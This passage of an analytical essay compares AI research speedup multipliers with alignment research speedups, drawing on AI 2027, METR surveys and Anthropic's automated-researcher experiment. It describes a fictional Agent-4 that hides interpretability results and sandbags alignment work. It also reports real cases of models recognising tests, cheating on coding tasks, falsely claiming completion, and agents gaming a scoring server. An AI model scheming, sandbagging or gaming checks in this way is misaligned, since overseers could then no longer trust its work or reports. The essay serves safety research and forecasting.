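| 2 | 89 | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 520 | 8 years |

With Davidson's latest value and the same multipliers, a step that takes a few months in the forecast takes eight years. For anyone planning to do alignment work during the takeoff, this difference could matter more than whether the multiplier is 25 or 10.

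Kokotajlo and Lifland think Davidson's values are too low. He mostly measures how much cheaper it becomes to reach the same performance, which they think misses most of the gain from entirely new abilities. For example, they say Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for this, but they don't think that is enough.

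Erdil and Barnett, who expect most of AI's value to come from wide use in the economy, argue instead that *r* is probably near or below 1 once one accounts for the need for experiments and data. Any explosion would then fade before algorithms became even ten times as efficient. Nobody has measured *r* for AI systems that do their own research, so both sides are extrapolating from human research.

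Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters at FutureSearch how long these steps would take. Four gave a combined estimate of 0.55 years from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, compared with 0.3 in the forecast. Three gave one year for the next step, which the forecast also puts at 0.3. They expected a takeoff two to three times slower, but still very fast.

### A survey question that would test the forecast

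METR put a similar question to outsiders in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, reported in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). In the survey, 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with outstanding records of prediction) were asked to suppose that AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. They estimated the probability that AI progress would then become more than three times as fast, with each year bringing as much improvement as the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5.

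This question is about overall progress, so its threshold of 3 corresponds to a multiplier of 5 for algorithms. The takeoff forecast uses that multiplier for a superhuman coder, and AI that matches top researchers should be more capable than a superhuman coder. Anyone who accepts the forecast should therefore think a threefold acceleration very likely with such AI.

Someone could give a low probability without rejecting the forecast. Matching top researchers on various tasks is a weaker condition than outperforming them at the whole job, and as Newman's exchange with Greenblatt showed, the few remaining tasks can account for most of the difference. METR ran the survey partly to find where experts disagree most, and with 18 participants, it is better suited to that than to producing a single estimate.

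### Changes since April 2025

Lifland's median forecast was already slower than the scenario around the time of publication. In a remark quoted in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he gave a 20% chance that AI would advance at least as fast as in the scenario, although he considered 2027 or 2028 the most likely year for superhuman coders to arrive. In May 2025 he revised the separate forecast of when a superhuman coder will arrive, which moved his own expected date somewhat later, according to AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025). The revision affects when the multiplier of 5 would begin but not its size.

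On 31 December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published a new model of when these systems will arrive and the takeoff that follows. *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains why the group makes its own forecasts instead of relying on surveys of experts. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for human-level AI was either 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined it. Answers also changed a great deal depending on whether the survey asked for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability.

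The same caution applies to the surveys behind the multipliers of 25 and 250, which had far fewer respondents, none of whom had experienced the situations they were asked about. Lifland discussed the path from superhuman coders to superintelligence again in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an August interview that also covers how his views on takeoff have changed.

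## How much alignment research does AI 2027's slowdown ending get from its multipliers?

The slowdown ending yields about 42 equivalent years of alignment research in five months if its multipliers apply in full to alignment. *AI 2027* doesn't claim that they do. Of the 42 years, 33 fall in February and March 2028, when people can no longer read the reasoning of the system doing the research. OpenBrain has its first aligned model by January, after only about 3 equivalent years.

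### The schedule

In October 2027, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to slow down. OpenBrain is two months ahead of DeepCent, and Agent-4 speeds up OpenBrain's AI research by a factor of 70. Only about ten people inside the secure project have spent a year or more working on how to align superhuman systems. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, raising the total to about fifty.

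The team cuts off the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. It then questions isolated older copies about their research, and they contradict one another. The team works out that Agent-4 has mostly solved interpretability. Agent-4 had hidden the results so that it could align its successor to itself. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models.

The team's next model, Safer-1, has to reason in English that people can read. It barely reaches a multiplier of 20 and is still misaligned, but people would notice any substantial plotting. In December, hundreds more alignment researchers join and use Safer-1 as a testbed. By January they have Safer-2, which has the goals its developers intended. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, Safer-2 roughly matches the October version of Agent-4, which suggests a multiplier of about 70. Safer-3 reaches 200 in February,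 when DeepCent's model is at 150, and Safer-4, a superintelligence, follows in April.

*AI 2027* doesn't add up the research this represents. The totals below come from multiplying each period by its multiplier.

| Period | System doing the research | Multiplier | Equivalent research years |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2027 | Safer-1 | 20 | 3.3 |
| January 2028 | Safer-2 | about 70 (inferred) | 5.8 |
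| February–March 2028 | Safer-3 | 200 | 33.3 |
| Five months | | 102 on average | 42.5 |

The table leaves out October because the story gives no multiplier for the month as a whole, in which OpenBrain first restricts Agent-4 and then replaces it. A month at Agent-3's June multiplier of 10 would add 0.8 years, and a month at 70 would add 5.8 years.

The totals are probably somewhat low, because the systems keep improving between the dates for which the story gives a multiplier. Suppose the multiplier climbs exponentially from 20 at the start of November to 70 at the start of January and 200 at the start of February. The five months then contain about 50 equivalent years of research, with 17 of them before February instead of 9. Most of the research still comes in the last two months.

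### How long is "many years"?

*AI 2027* doesn't give a multiplier for alignment research, but it does say that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do this work alone. Readers can calculate the average multiplier this implies by choosing a number for "many".

| Years that hundreds of people would need | Multiplier if most of the work comes before Safer-2 (2 months) | Multiplier if the work continues until Safer-4 (5 months) |
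|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 12 |
| 10 | 60 | 24 |
| 20 | 120 | 48 |
| 40 | 240 | 96 |

The stated multipliers are high enough for every row of the last column. The middle column is harder to reconcile with the story, because even 5 years of work would need a multiplier of 30, and Safer-1's is 20. If the multiplier climbs smoothly from 20 to 70, the two months contain 6.7 equivalent years, which is enough for 5 years of work but not 10.

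The remark covers OpenBrain's whole strategy, so making Safer-3 and its successors safe may account for most of the many years. In that case, finding a training method that gives a model the right goals would be one of the quicker parts, taking perhaps three to seven years of human work. That seems optimistic for a field that the story describes as having no consensus on what is safe.

Another inferred figure comes from the race ending, in which OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* recalled that Agent-4 takes about ten simulated years, or two real months, to align its successor to itself. That is a multiplier of about 60, in line with Agent-4's 50 to 70 for AI research. Unlike OpenBrain's people, however, Agent-4 has already mostly solved interpretability and doesn't have to wait for people to check whether its method really works.

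### Similar speeds, different results

The story also shows how far an alignment multiplier can fall below a capability multiplier. In September, Agent-4 makes algorithmic progress 50 times faster, but it deliberately underperforms on alignment research, though only on the small fraction that might solve the alignment problem or expose its scheming. On that fraction, OpenBrain's alignment multiplier could be below 1, because the company relies on Agent-4 for work that people might otherwise do themselves.

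OpenBrain still gains from Agent-4's research, because humans can understand the interpretability results it hid. The table of equivalent years doesn't include this gain. OpenBrain also uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, since people could hardly keep up with research at that pace unaided. The plan's first step therefore depends on useful work from a system the team already suspects.

DeepCent's model has a multiplier of 150 in February, compared with Safer-3's 200, but DeepCent never solves alignment. It needs a strategy that is quick and sacrifices little performance, so it adopts one that everyone present thinks will probably work. Its next model, DeepCent-2, is completely misaligned. The gap between the multipliers can't explain such opposite results. OpenBrain succeeds because it accepts a weaker model that people can understand and then uses that model to test its training methods.

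By making that choice, OpenBrain gives up the equivalent of about 8 years of research, though it couldn't have trusted that research. Two months at Agent-4's multiplier of 70 would have been equivalent to 11.7 years of research, compared with 3.3 years at Safer-1's multiplier of 20.

People still read the experiment reports and safety cases and argue about what to do, because they don't fully trust the AI systems. At a multiplier of 20, they have 18 days to review each year's worth of research. At 70 they have 5 days, and at 200 they have less than 2.

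OpenBrain has Safer-2 check Safer-3, whose reasoning Safer-2 can follow but people can't. This could work if Safer-2 is aligned and can recognise problems in a more capable system. But the 33 equivalent years of research in February and March are then only as reliable as the roughly 3 that produced Safer-2.

By April the human role has shrunk further. Almost half a million copies of Safer-4 work at 40 times human speed, and the human alignment researchers "can't hope to keep up". The safety case looks sound, but AI systems wrote most of it. Some staff beg for more time. When asked for advice in February, Safer-3 had answered that more leeway to proceed cautiously could reduce the risk of losing control of its successors.

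### What the ending gets from other assumptions

A higher multiplier lets OpenBrain try more ideas before DeepCent catches up, but the ending relies on separate assumptions that some of those ideas work, that people can tell which ones do, and that OpenBrain keeps its lead.

Readable reasoning matters most because the team judges each training method by comparing what it wanted the model to learn with what the model writes in its private reasoning. If that reasoning were misleading, faster experiments would produce wrong conclusions sooner. Safer-1 reasons in English, and the team avoids training that reasoning to look good, because such training might teach the model to hide its intentions. The team also has other software paraphrase the text to make secret codes harder to use. For large tasks, separate copies make the plan, explain it and carry it out.

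A published reply, *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, argues that models of this kind are unlikely to become good enough at research. It extrapolates from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI models can complete, which seemed to grow more slowly between April and August 2025. It estimates that a readable model as good as a superhuman coder would need about 5,000 trillion tokens of training text, while all the posts on Facebook probably contain 140 trillion. The first superhuman coders would then have to use another design, perhaps one that reasons in streams of numbers that people can't read. OpenBrain would have to invent a readable alternative before it could build Safer-1, and nobody knows how well that alternative would perform.

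This extrapolation rests on a slowdown that did not last. The best model in the reply's data could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person about two and a quarter hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts the same measure at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The reply's numbers are therefore out of date, but its question about design is still a good one. The ending assumes that readable reasoning cuts OpenBrain's research speed multiplier from 70 to 20, a factor of 3.5. If the reduction were much larger, Safer-1 would be too slow to help in the time available.

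The team also finds a training method that works within about two months. It gets there by training many misaligned models, noticing from their thoughts what went wrong, and trying again. A multiplier of 20 does help with this, because it allows many more attempts. But the number of attempts the problem needs is an assumption, and the story has chosen one that fits. (The effect of a multiplier of 5 instead of 20 belongs with the break-even calculations.)

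More people and more computers also speed up the research. OpenBrain goes from about ten experienced alignment researchers to hundreds in roughly three months. If the takeoff forecast's estimate for AI research also holds for alignment, going from 10 people to 300 would make alignment research three times as fast before any help from AI.

In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AI projects of five trailing American companies. OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's 10%. This works because the other companies' leaders agree not to sue and accept token payments in return for a role in the merged project.

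OpenBrain may also devote far more of that computing power to alignment training, and *AI 2027* gives the example of 40% instead of 1%. Together with the larger total, that would give alignment training 100 times as much computing power as before (40% of 50%, compared with 1% of 20%). This increase doesn't come from faster research. A company could raise the share to 40% today if it accepted slower progress on capabilities.

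The two-month lead accounts for only roughly the first 3 of the 42 equivalent research years, because OpenBrain has used it up by December, when the two companies' models are about equally capable. The other 39 come during a close race, which OpenBrain can sustain only because it has extra computers and because American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by about 25% in December and 40% by February.

So besides a two-month lead and a multiplier of 20, someone who wants to copy this plan would need a government willing to merge an industry within weeks and a rival that is still behind after the two months are used up.

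### What its creators think of it

Kokotajlo and his co-authors acknowledge most of this. They write that the ending makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and shows how people might muddle through with luck, rude awakenings and the right people winning power struggles. They don't recommend the ending, but they think many, most notably Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like it. They add that most of the people they have spoken to at leading AI companies don't expect to need a slowdown at all.

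The AI 2027 team also thinks the 2027 takeoff could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower. Lifland told AXRP in an August 2026 interview that the team developed the story and the numerical forecasts partly in parallel. Making the story's takeoff twice as fast or slow would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team made few such changes. The forecast helped place the milestones relative to one another, but otherwise it mainly explained the team's reasoning.

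The ending's multipliers of 70, 20, 200 and 150 are therefore best read as details that fit a plausible story. Nobody calculated how much alignment research the problem needs and checked whether the multipliers would provide that much.

Lifland also said the team tried for a while to write an ending that would turn out well even if two or three months were too short to solve alignment. They couldn't make it realistic because the geopolitical assumptions it needed were too hard to believe. He said all the authors would agree that OpenBrain does not have enough leeway to be very confident of success. Filan asked whether humanity gets luckier in the slowdown ending than it should, and Lifland said yes.

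AI 2027 uses a short timetable because that was the one that could be made politically plausible, and then assumes a version of the technical problem that could be solved in that time. This matters to anyone who cites the slowdown ending as evidence that months are enough.

### Plan A: ten years instead of five months

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the delay. The proposal is the longer slowdown that the group had previously been unable to write. *AI 2040* calls it Plan A, "the least bad plan we currently know of".

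The letter matches a scale that *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) set out nine months earlier. The scale ranks plans by how much political will they require and how much time they leave for safety work. Plan A has 10 years and strong international cooperation. In Plan B, the US government secures 1 to 3 years. In Plan C, a leading company uses up its own lead of 2 to 9 months. The slowdown ending starts closest to Plan C and then gets help from the government.

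The calendar time in each plan determines how high a multiplier it would need to match the research in the slowdown ending.

| Plan | Calendar time for safety work | Multiplier needed for 9 equivalent years (the ending up to January) | Multiplier needed for 42 equivalent years (the whole ending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 years | about 1 | 4 |
| Plan B | 1 to 3 years | 3 to 9 | 14 to 42 |
| Plan C | 2 to 9 months | 12 to 54 | 56 to 252 |

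Under Plan A, people with no speedup could do as much research as the ending contains up to January. To match the whole ending, they would need a multiplier of 4, which is less than *AI 2027* gives to an AI that has only automated coding. At that multiplier, they would have about three months to review each year's worth of research, instead of less than two days.

A decade would also leave time to learn from real use, which Newman thinks the pace of *AI 2027* doesn't allow. The extra time would let researchers wait for a rival method to fail before they depend on their own.

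*AI 2040 Plan A* still relies on some automated alignment research. A member of the team, commenting on the plan, thinks people should mostly hand the remaining problems over to AI systems by the end of the scenario. He worries that making the systems philosophically competent enough may be very difficult and won't happen by default, and he wishes the team had thought about this more carefully. A decade makes the handover less hurried, but the people doing it still have to know whether they can trust the systems.

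The team also wrote an alignment roadmap for the worse case in which a company has only Plan C's lead. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers whether the company should pause as soon as it might lose control of smarter systems, or continue to a higher capability threshold first. The roadmap leans towards the later pause, which adds some risk of losing control but gives the company more time to make the handover safe.

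A two-month pause provides 3.3 equivalent years of alignment research with a system like Safer-1, and 33 with one like Safer-3. A company with a fixed lead therefore gets far more research by pausing late, but only if the stronger system is trustworthy enough to do it. By pausing late, the company risks ending up with a system like Agent-4, which is fast but holds back on the research that matters.

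Plan A's main weakness is political. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the plan seems to assume American leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. He also thought the government was more likely to take over the AI companies than the plan allows, and pointed to the Defense Production Act, the law the slowdown ending relies on.

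Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), a company column and so a weaker source than the plan itself, reports that the team gives Plan A a 3 to 15% chance of happening and considers Plan D the most likely path, at 25 to 50%. In Greenblatt's version of Plan D, a small group inside a company works on the risks with limited computing power and little support from anyone else. The group would not have the decade that Plan A allows, or the hundreds of researchers and half of the world's AI chips available in the slowdown ending.

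## Does a speedup of AI research carry over to alignment research?

A speedup of AI research probably carries over only in part to alignment research. AI can speed up coding and small experiments at least as much in alignment as in capabilities research. So far it helps much less with deciding what to test and whether the results show that a system is safe, and alignment depends more on those judgements. Nobody has published a well-supported alignment multiplier. The few rough estimates from people who do this work range from 1.5 to 5, and each covers only a small part of the field.

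Aschenbrenner's multiplier of 10, *AI 2027*'s 25 and the nearly 2 that METR found at Anthropic are all for capabilities research. Anyone who uses one of them in an alignment plan assumes that alignment research speeds up just as much, which Aschenbrenner doubted.

The two speeds are also hard to compare. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note that a researcher wrote for colleagues on the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, points out there is no objective way to convert progress in one field into progress in the other. People need to solve alignment for a given level of capability before systems at that level exist. The progress multiplier partly avoids the conversion problem, because it compares each field only with itself. But equal multipliers don't mean that alignment will be solved in time. If alignment was already falling behind without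 AI, speeding up both fields tenfold makes it fall behind ten times as fast.

### Why alignment research might speed up less

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. In "number-go-up" research, they look at a single figure, such as how well a model predicts text from the internet. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data. In conceptual research, nobody can test an idea before having to rely on it, so people can judge it only by thinking and arguing. Einstein's theory of relativity isn't conceptual in this sense, because physicists could check its mathematics and its predictions.

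Capabilities research includes a lot of work to improve measurable scores and some normal science. Alignment research includes both, but also conceptual work, such as identifying new threats or writing a safety case. Carlsmith worries most about automating the conceptual work, because people have a weak record of settling disagreements in fields like philosophy and futurism. If experts can't agree on which work is good, a developer will struggle to train an AI to do good work.

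Developers increasingly train models on tasks that a computer can check, so models improve fastest where answers are clearly right or wrong. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) predicts an "asymmetric speedup" partly for this reason. Its example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The best model solved about 20% of them when the benchmark came out in 2024, and several models passed 85% by early 2026. Researchers mostly lack such scores for the properties they want from an aligned system, such as not deceiving people, not seeking power and accepting correction.

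A model can also spoil an alignment test by recognising it. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model mentioned being tested in about 1% of transcripts, while probes of its internal activity showed signs that it recognised the test in 29% of them. When Anthropic suppressed this internal signal, the model misbehaved modestly more often. This is less of a problem for capabilities research, because recognising a maths exam doesn't help a model solve the problems.

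Lermen goes too far, though, in saying that models can't fake high performance on capability tests. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29% of samples. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites both figures from the developers' own reports.

Carlsmith takes some comfort from the fact that companies can't automate capabilities research, or much else, with models that cheat. This gives them strong reasons to find better ways of judging AI work, which alignment researchers could also use. But he adds that these methods might arrive too late in a takeoff, and that mistakes in alignment can do far more harm than mistakes in capabilities research. A company can restart a training run that cheating has ruined, but if cheating ruins a safety case, the company may release a dangerous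 system.

The note for the AI Security Institute's alignment team explains this difference by analogy with drug testing. Giving a drug to patients is the most informative test, but it could kill them. Researchers can safely test the drug in a petri dish instead, though the results may mislead them. A company can test an AI worker fairly safely by putting it to work and seeing whether profits rise. The equivalent test of an alignment method would be to release a superintelligence and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Alignment researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, and they may not get a second chance if it misleads them.

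AI systems might also do alignment research badly on purpose, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. They could sabotage it or hold back good ideas. A scheming AI would have a clear motive to do this in alignment research, which might expose it, but much less motive in capabilities research. In April 2025, Carlsmith thought that the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming, and that the first AI systems able to do top-level alignment research might not be scheming either. If they were scheming, he would be more hopeful about getting useful empirical work from them than conceptual work, because people can check empirical work more reliably. The alignment multiplier could then be high for experiments and close to 1 for conceptual work.

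Even trustworthy and very capable AI might not be enough to speed up alignment research. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argues that structural barriers hold back automated alignment research more than a lack of intelligence does. It rejects the assumption that alignment research will become more productive as AI becomes more capable and more dangerous. Some forecasters rely on that assumption when they expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. If the paper is right, they can't count on better models to do that work then unless developers have built the institutions to use them.

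### Why it might speed up as much or more

The best argument that AI could speed up alignment research more than capabilities research is about computing power. Aschenbrenner considers it the most important bottleneck in capabilities research, while Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments "often require much less compute". Suppose waiting for experiments takes half the time in a capabilities project and a tenth in an alignment project. If AI makes everything else instant, the speedup multiplier is 2 for the capabilities project and 10 for the alignment project.

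Those shares are only an illustration, and the advantage depends on small experiments being informative enough. Carlsmith gives the example of pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training. If the usual methods produced scheming models, researchers would have to try many other forms of pre-training, and alignment experiments could quickly become expensive.

A safety researcher describes how this can happen in *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*. The researcher first estimated that better tools alone could make work on one research agenda 3 to 5 times as fast. When the experiments moved from toy models to real ones, runs that had taken less than an hour took more than three, and the results became harder to interpret. The researcher's estimate for another 6 to 12 months of progress in tools fell to 1.5 to 2 times the pace of a year earlier. This is one person's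 impression of one agenda, but it is a reason to doubt that speedups on toy problems will carry over to the systems researchers worry about.

A second argument is that few people have worked on alignment, so many easy discoveries may remain. That seems plausible, and AI systems could try many neglected ideas. But Carlsmith points out that a young field also has fewer examples of good work to train AI on and fewer experts to give feedback.

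Leike's argument that a small field gains more from the same number of AI workers holds only if the AI's research adds to what people produce. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts this with a multiplicative model, in which people act as managers who direct and judge the AI's work. The gain then depends on how well those people understand the subject, so a small field with few good judges doesn't have the advantage Leike describes. The multiplicative model seems to fit conceptual alignment work better, because judging that work is the hard part.

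A developer can also assign AI workers to alignment much faster than it could hire or retrain people. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 50 of whom work on alignment, and then gets AI systems that can do the work of 10,000 more.

| How the company divides the AI labour | Alignment labour | Capabilities labour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to alignment, as with its staff | 11 times as much | 11 times as much |
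| Half to alignment | 101 times as much | 6 times as much |

Progress would rise much less than labour, for the reasons Aschenbrenner gives. Still, a company has a lot of influence over which field speeds up more. Assuming a high alignment multiplier therefore partly means predicting that companies will choose to prioritise alignment, and OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team is a reason to doubt that they will.

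Carlsmith also thinks automating the empirical part of alignment would help with the conceptual part. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on ways to judge difficult work, such as having AI systems debate each other or splitting a question into smaller ones. They could also improve interpretability, so that people could tell whether an AI was trying to deceive them. He is cautiously optimistic that this would be enough to build an automated researcher as good as the top human experts, without any major conceptual advance. But he assumes that safe superintelligence would require a lot of new conceptual work.

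Even conceptual research might be easier to automate than it looks. It doesn't have to wait for experiments, and Carlsmith already found AI models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. But better philosophy from AI doesn't speed up alignment research until someone can tell which of its arguments to believe.

### What limits each kind of alignment work

These arguments apply to different parts of alignment research, so one multiplier for the whole field can be misleading.

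| Kind of work | What AI can speed up most | What limits the speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods tested on benchmarks | Trying many variants | Measurement, then computing power for large models |
| Interpretability | Building and running the tools | Labour on small models, computing power on large ones, and judgement about what the findings mean |
| Evaluations | Writing and running tests | Measurement |
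| Theory | Proving precisely stated results | Human judgement about which questions and definitions are right |
| Judging whether a system is safe | Gathering evidence | Human judgement about what the evidence adds up to |

Research on training methods is the easiest to automate, because AI systems can try many variants and keep whatever improves the score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten failures that researchers could measure with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools. The paper warns that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Its experiments also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The speedup multiplier could therefore be much lower for improving the behaviour people care about than for raising benchmark scores.

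Interpretability is more mixed. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) separates technical work with a clear specification from open-ended work. Training a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, is well specified if the settings are already chosen, while working out what a feature represents is open-ended. In March 2026 he expected AI to do nearly all the well-specified work in alignment within 6 to 12 months. He was less sure how fast the open-ended work would follow, but he expected AI to help with it, partly by trying many possibilities.

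AI can also write many evaluations, but more tests help only if they measure the right thing. A small mistake can ruin a test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of an AI agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model recognize that it is being tested for scheming. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, and a reviewer might not think to look for it.

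Theoretical work needs almost no computing power, but Africa thinks the slow part is turning a vague concern into a precise question. For example, to test for deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, researchers need a definition precise enough to make them confident that the test measures the right thing. Three of the five research agendas he considered explicitly lacked the right precise questions. AI can suggest 20 definitions, but somebody still has to recognise the one that captures the concern. He also expects AI to automate well-specified mathematical work 6 to 12 months later than experimental work.

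Deciding whether a system is safe may speed up least. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes a case in which AI agents produce ten papers, each with evidence that the next system isn't scheming. The papers might all depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, which would make them less reassuring than ten independent pieces of evidence.

Suppose people start out thinking there is a 50% chance of scheming, and each of ten papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the theory they all rely on is wrong and the papers provide no evidence, the probability is about 5% (0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1%). A thousand more papers based on the same theory would barely reduce it, so researchers would have to test the theory itself or find evidence that doesn't depend on it. In this case, using AI to produce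 papers 100 times faster would hardly bring the decision any closer.

The time people need to check the evidence adds to the unaccelerated share as well.

### The few published estimates

Carlsmith and Lermen argue about whether AI research or alignment research will speed up more, but neither gives a multiplier for alignment. Most forecasts of a speedup treat AI research as one field. In METR's survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, for example, experts gave a 20% chance that AI research as a whole would go three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%.

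The estimates that do concern alignment or safety research are these:

| Source | Work it covers | Estimated speedup | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Making vague alignment concerns precise | About 2 times, with no big jump before September 2027 | His judgement, with little quantitative evidence |
| *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, original estimate | One agenda, using toy models | 3 to 5 times | The researcher's own experience |
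| *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, updated estimate | The same agenda, using real models | 1.5 to 2 times | The researcher's own experience |

Africa's figure is a task speedup, because it covers only one part of the work. The other two are closer to progress multipliers, but for a single agenda. None of the three figures covers an AI as good as the best human researchers, which the plans assume. They are better evidence about the next year or two than about the multipliers of 20 and above in *AI 2027*.

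*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* comes closest to comparing the two fields. It forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will reach a tenfold speedup before safety research does. It scores five areas of each field on seven factors, such as the quality of feedback and the need for computing power, and the scores combine the author's judgements with ratings from AI models. Higher scores mean that AI should speed up the area more easily. Capabilities averaged 6.45 and safety 5.21. These scores aren't multipliers, so the 24% gap isn't an estimate of how much faster capabilities research will go.

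The scores behind the averages also overlap a lot. Interpretability, work on controlling untrusted AI, and tests for dangerous capabilities all scored higher than improving pre-training algorithms, which needs a lot of computing power. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04.

The two most heavily weighted factors nearly cancel out. Capabilities research scores about 4 points higher on feedback, and safety research scores about 3.6 points higher on needing less computing power. Most of the remaining lead for capabilities research comes from its larger share of routine engineering, the risk that scheming AI would sabotage safety work, and companies' incentives. If the author had given computing power a little more than twice as much weight, safety research would score higher overall. The author spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take it lightly, so the forecast is useful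 as a list of reasons but is weak evidence about which field will speed up first.

If, as Africa estimates, AI only doubles the speed of making concerns precise, that work still takes half its original time. By Amdahl's law, even if AI does everything else instantly, the alignment multiplier can reach 10 only if this work took up no more than a fifth of the original research time. If it took up half, the limit is 4. Africa considers this work the main bottleneck in most of his team's agendas, so a multiplier below 10 seems more likely for as long as his estimate holds. He thinks better ways to check claims about alignment would do the most to change this, and AI could become good at such work quite suddenly.

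## What speedups have been measured so far?

The best measurement of a progress multiplier so far is METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. That speedup applies to work on making models more capable. Nobody has measured a progress multiplier for alignment research, although in two Anthropic experiments AI agents outperformed people at a particular alignment task.

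People also cite much bigger numbers, including 4, 52 and 15,000. Most of these measure how good a result was or how little training a method needed, and none is a progress multiplier.

### Nine agents and one alignment problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an Anthropic experiment of April 2026 in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision. The aim is to train a strong model (the student) using only the judgements of a weaker one (the teacher), as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. Both the teacher and the student were small, and the main task was to judge which of two chat replies people would prefer.

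The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between teacher and student it closed:

**gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct answers − teacher's score)**

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and a student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time. If a method recovers 0.23 of that gap, its student is right 64.6% of the time. If it recovers 0.97, its student is right 79.4% of the time.

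Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in another five days. They worked a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Each agent could freely propose ideas, write code and train models, and it shared its findings with the others. It sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned a score. A training run took less than two hours, so the agents could test many ideas.

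People still chose the problem, built the tests, supplied code for the existing methods and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Anthropic reports that without separate starting points, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under three times as much of the gap as the two people had. Giving the agents a fixed workflow also worsened their results.

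The agents' best method also worked on other kinds of task. It recovered 0.94 of the gap in maths and 0.47 in coding, and in coding it still did twice as well as the best human-tuned method. Their second-best method recovered 0.75 in maths but made the student worse at coding.

The unsuccessful trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic's summary describes the method used in the trial as the agents' most effective, but the technical write-up identifies it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original task. The trial therefore reveals little about the method that scored 0.97.

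The agents also cheated. In maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose, and others trained many copies of a model and kept the one that scored best by chance.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught and doesn't think the cheating invalidates the results. But someone has to look for cheating every time, which takes up some of the time the agents save.

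Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent inventing them. They expect verification to get harder if developers train agents only to achieve high scores.

### Why four times better is not four times faster

The agents' score was 4.2 times the human score (0.97 / 0.23). A speedup compares the time taken to reach the same result, so this ratio of scores is not a speedup.

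The scale makes the ratio even less meaningful. The maximum score is 1, for recovering the whole gap, so once the people had scored 0.23, the ratio could hardly exceed 4.3, however fast the agents worked. If the people had scored 0.5, the same performance by the agents would have given a ratio below 2.

Other ways of comparing the same experiment give very different answers. The table's total of 112 human hours is based on the assumption that the two people each worked eight hours a day for seven days. The agents started from the human result, so their own gain was 0.74.

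| Comparison | People | Agents | Agents relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.23 | 0.97 | 4.2 times |
| Gain per calendar day | 0.033 | 0.148 | 4.5 times |
| Gain per hour worked | 0.0021 | 0.0009 | 0.45 times |

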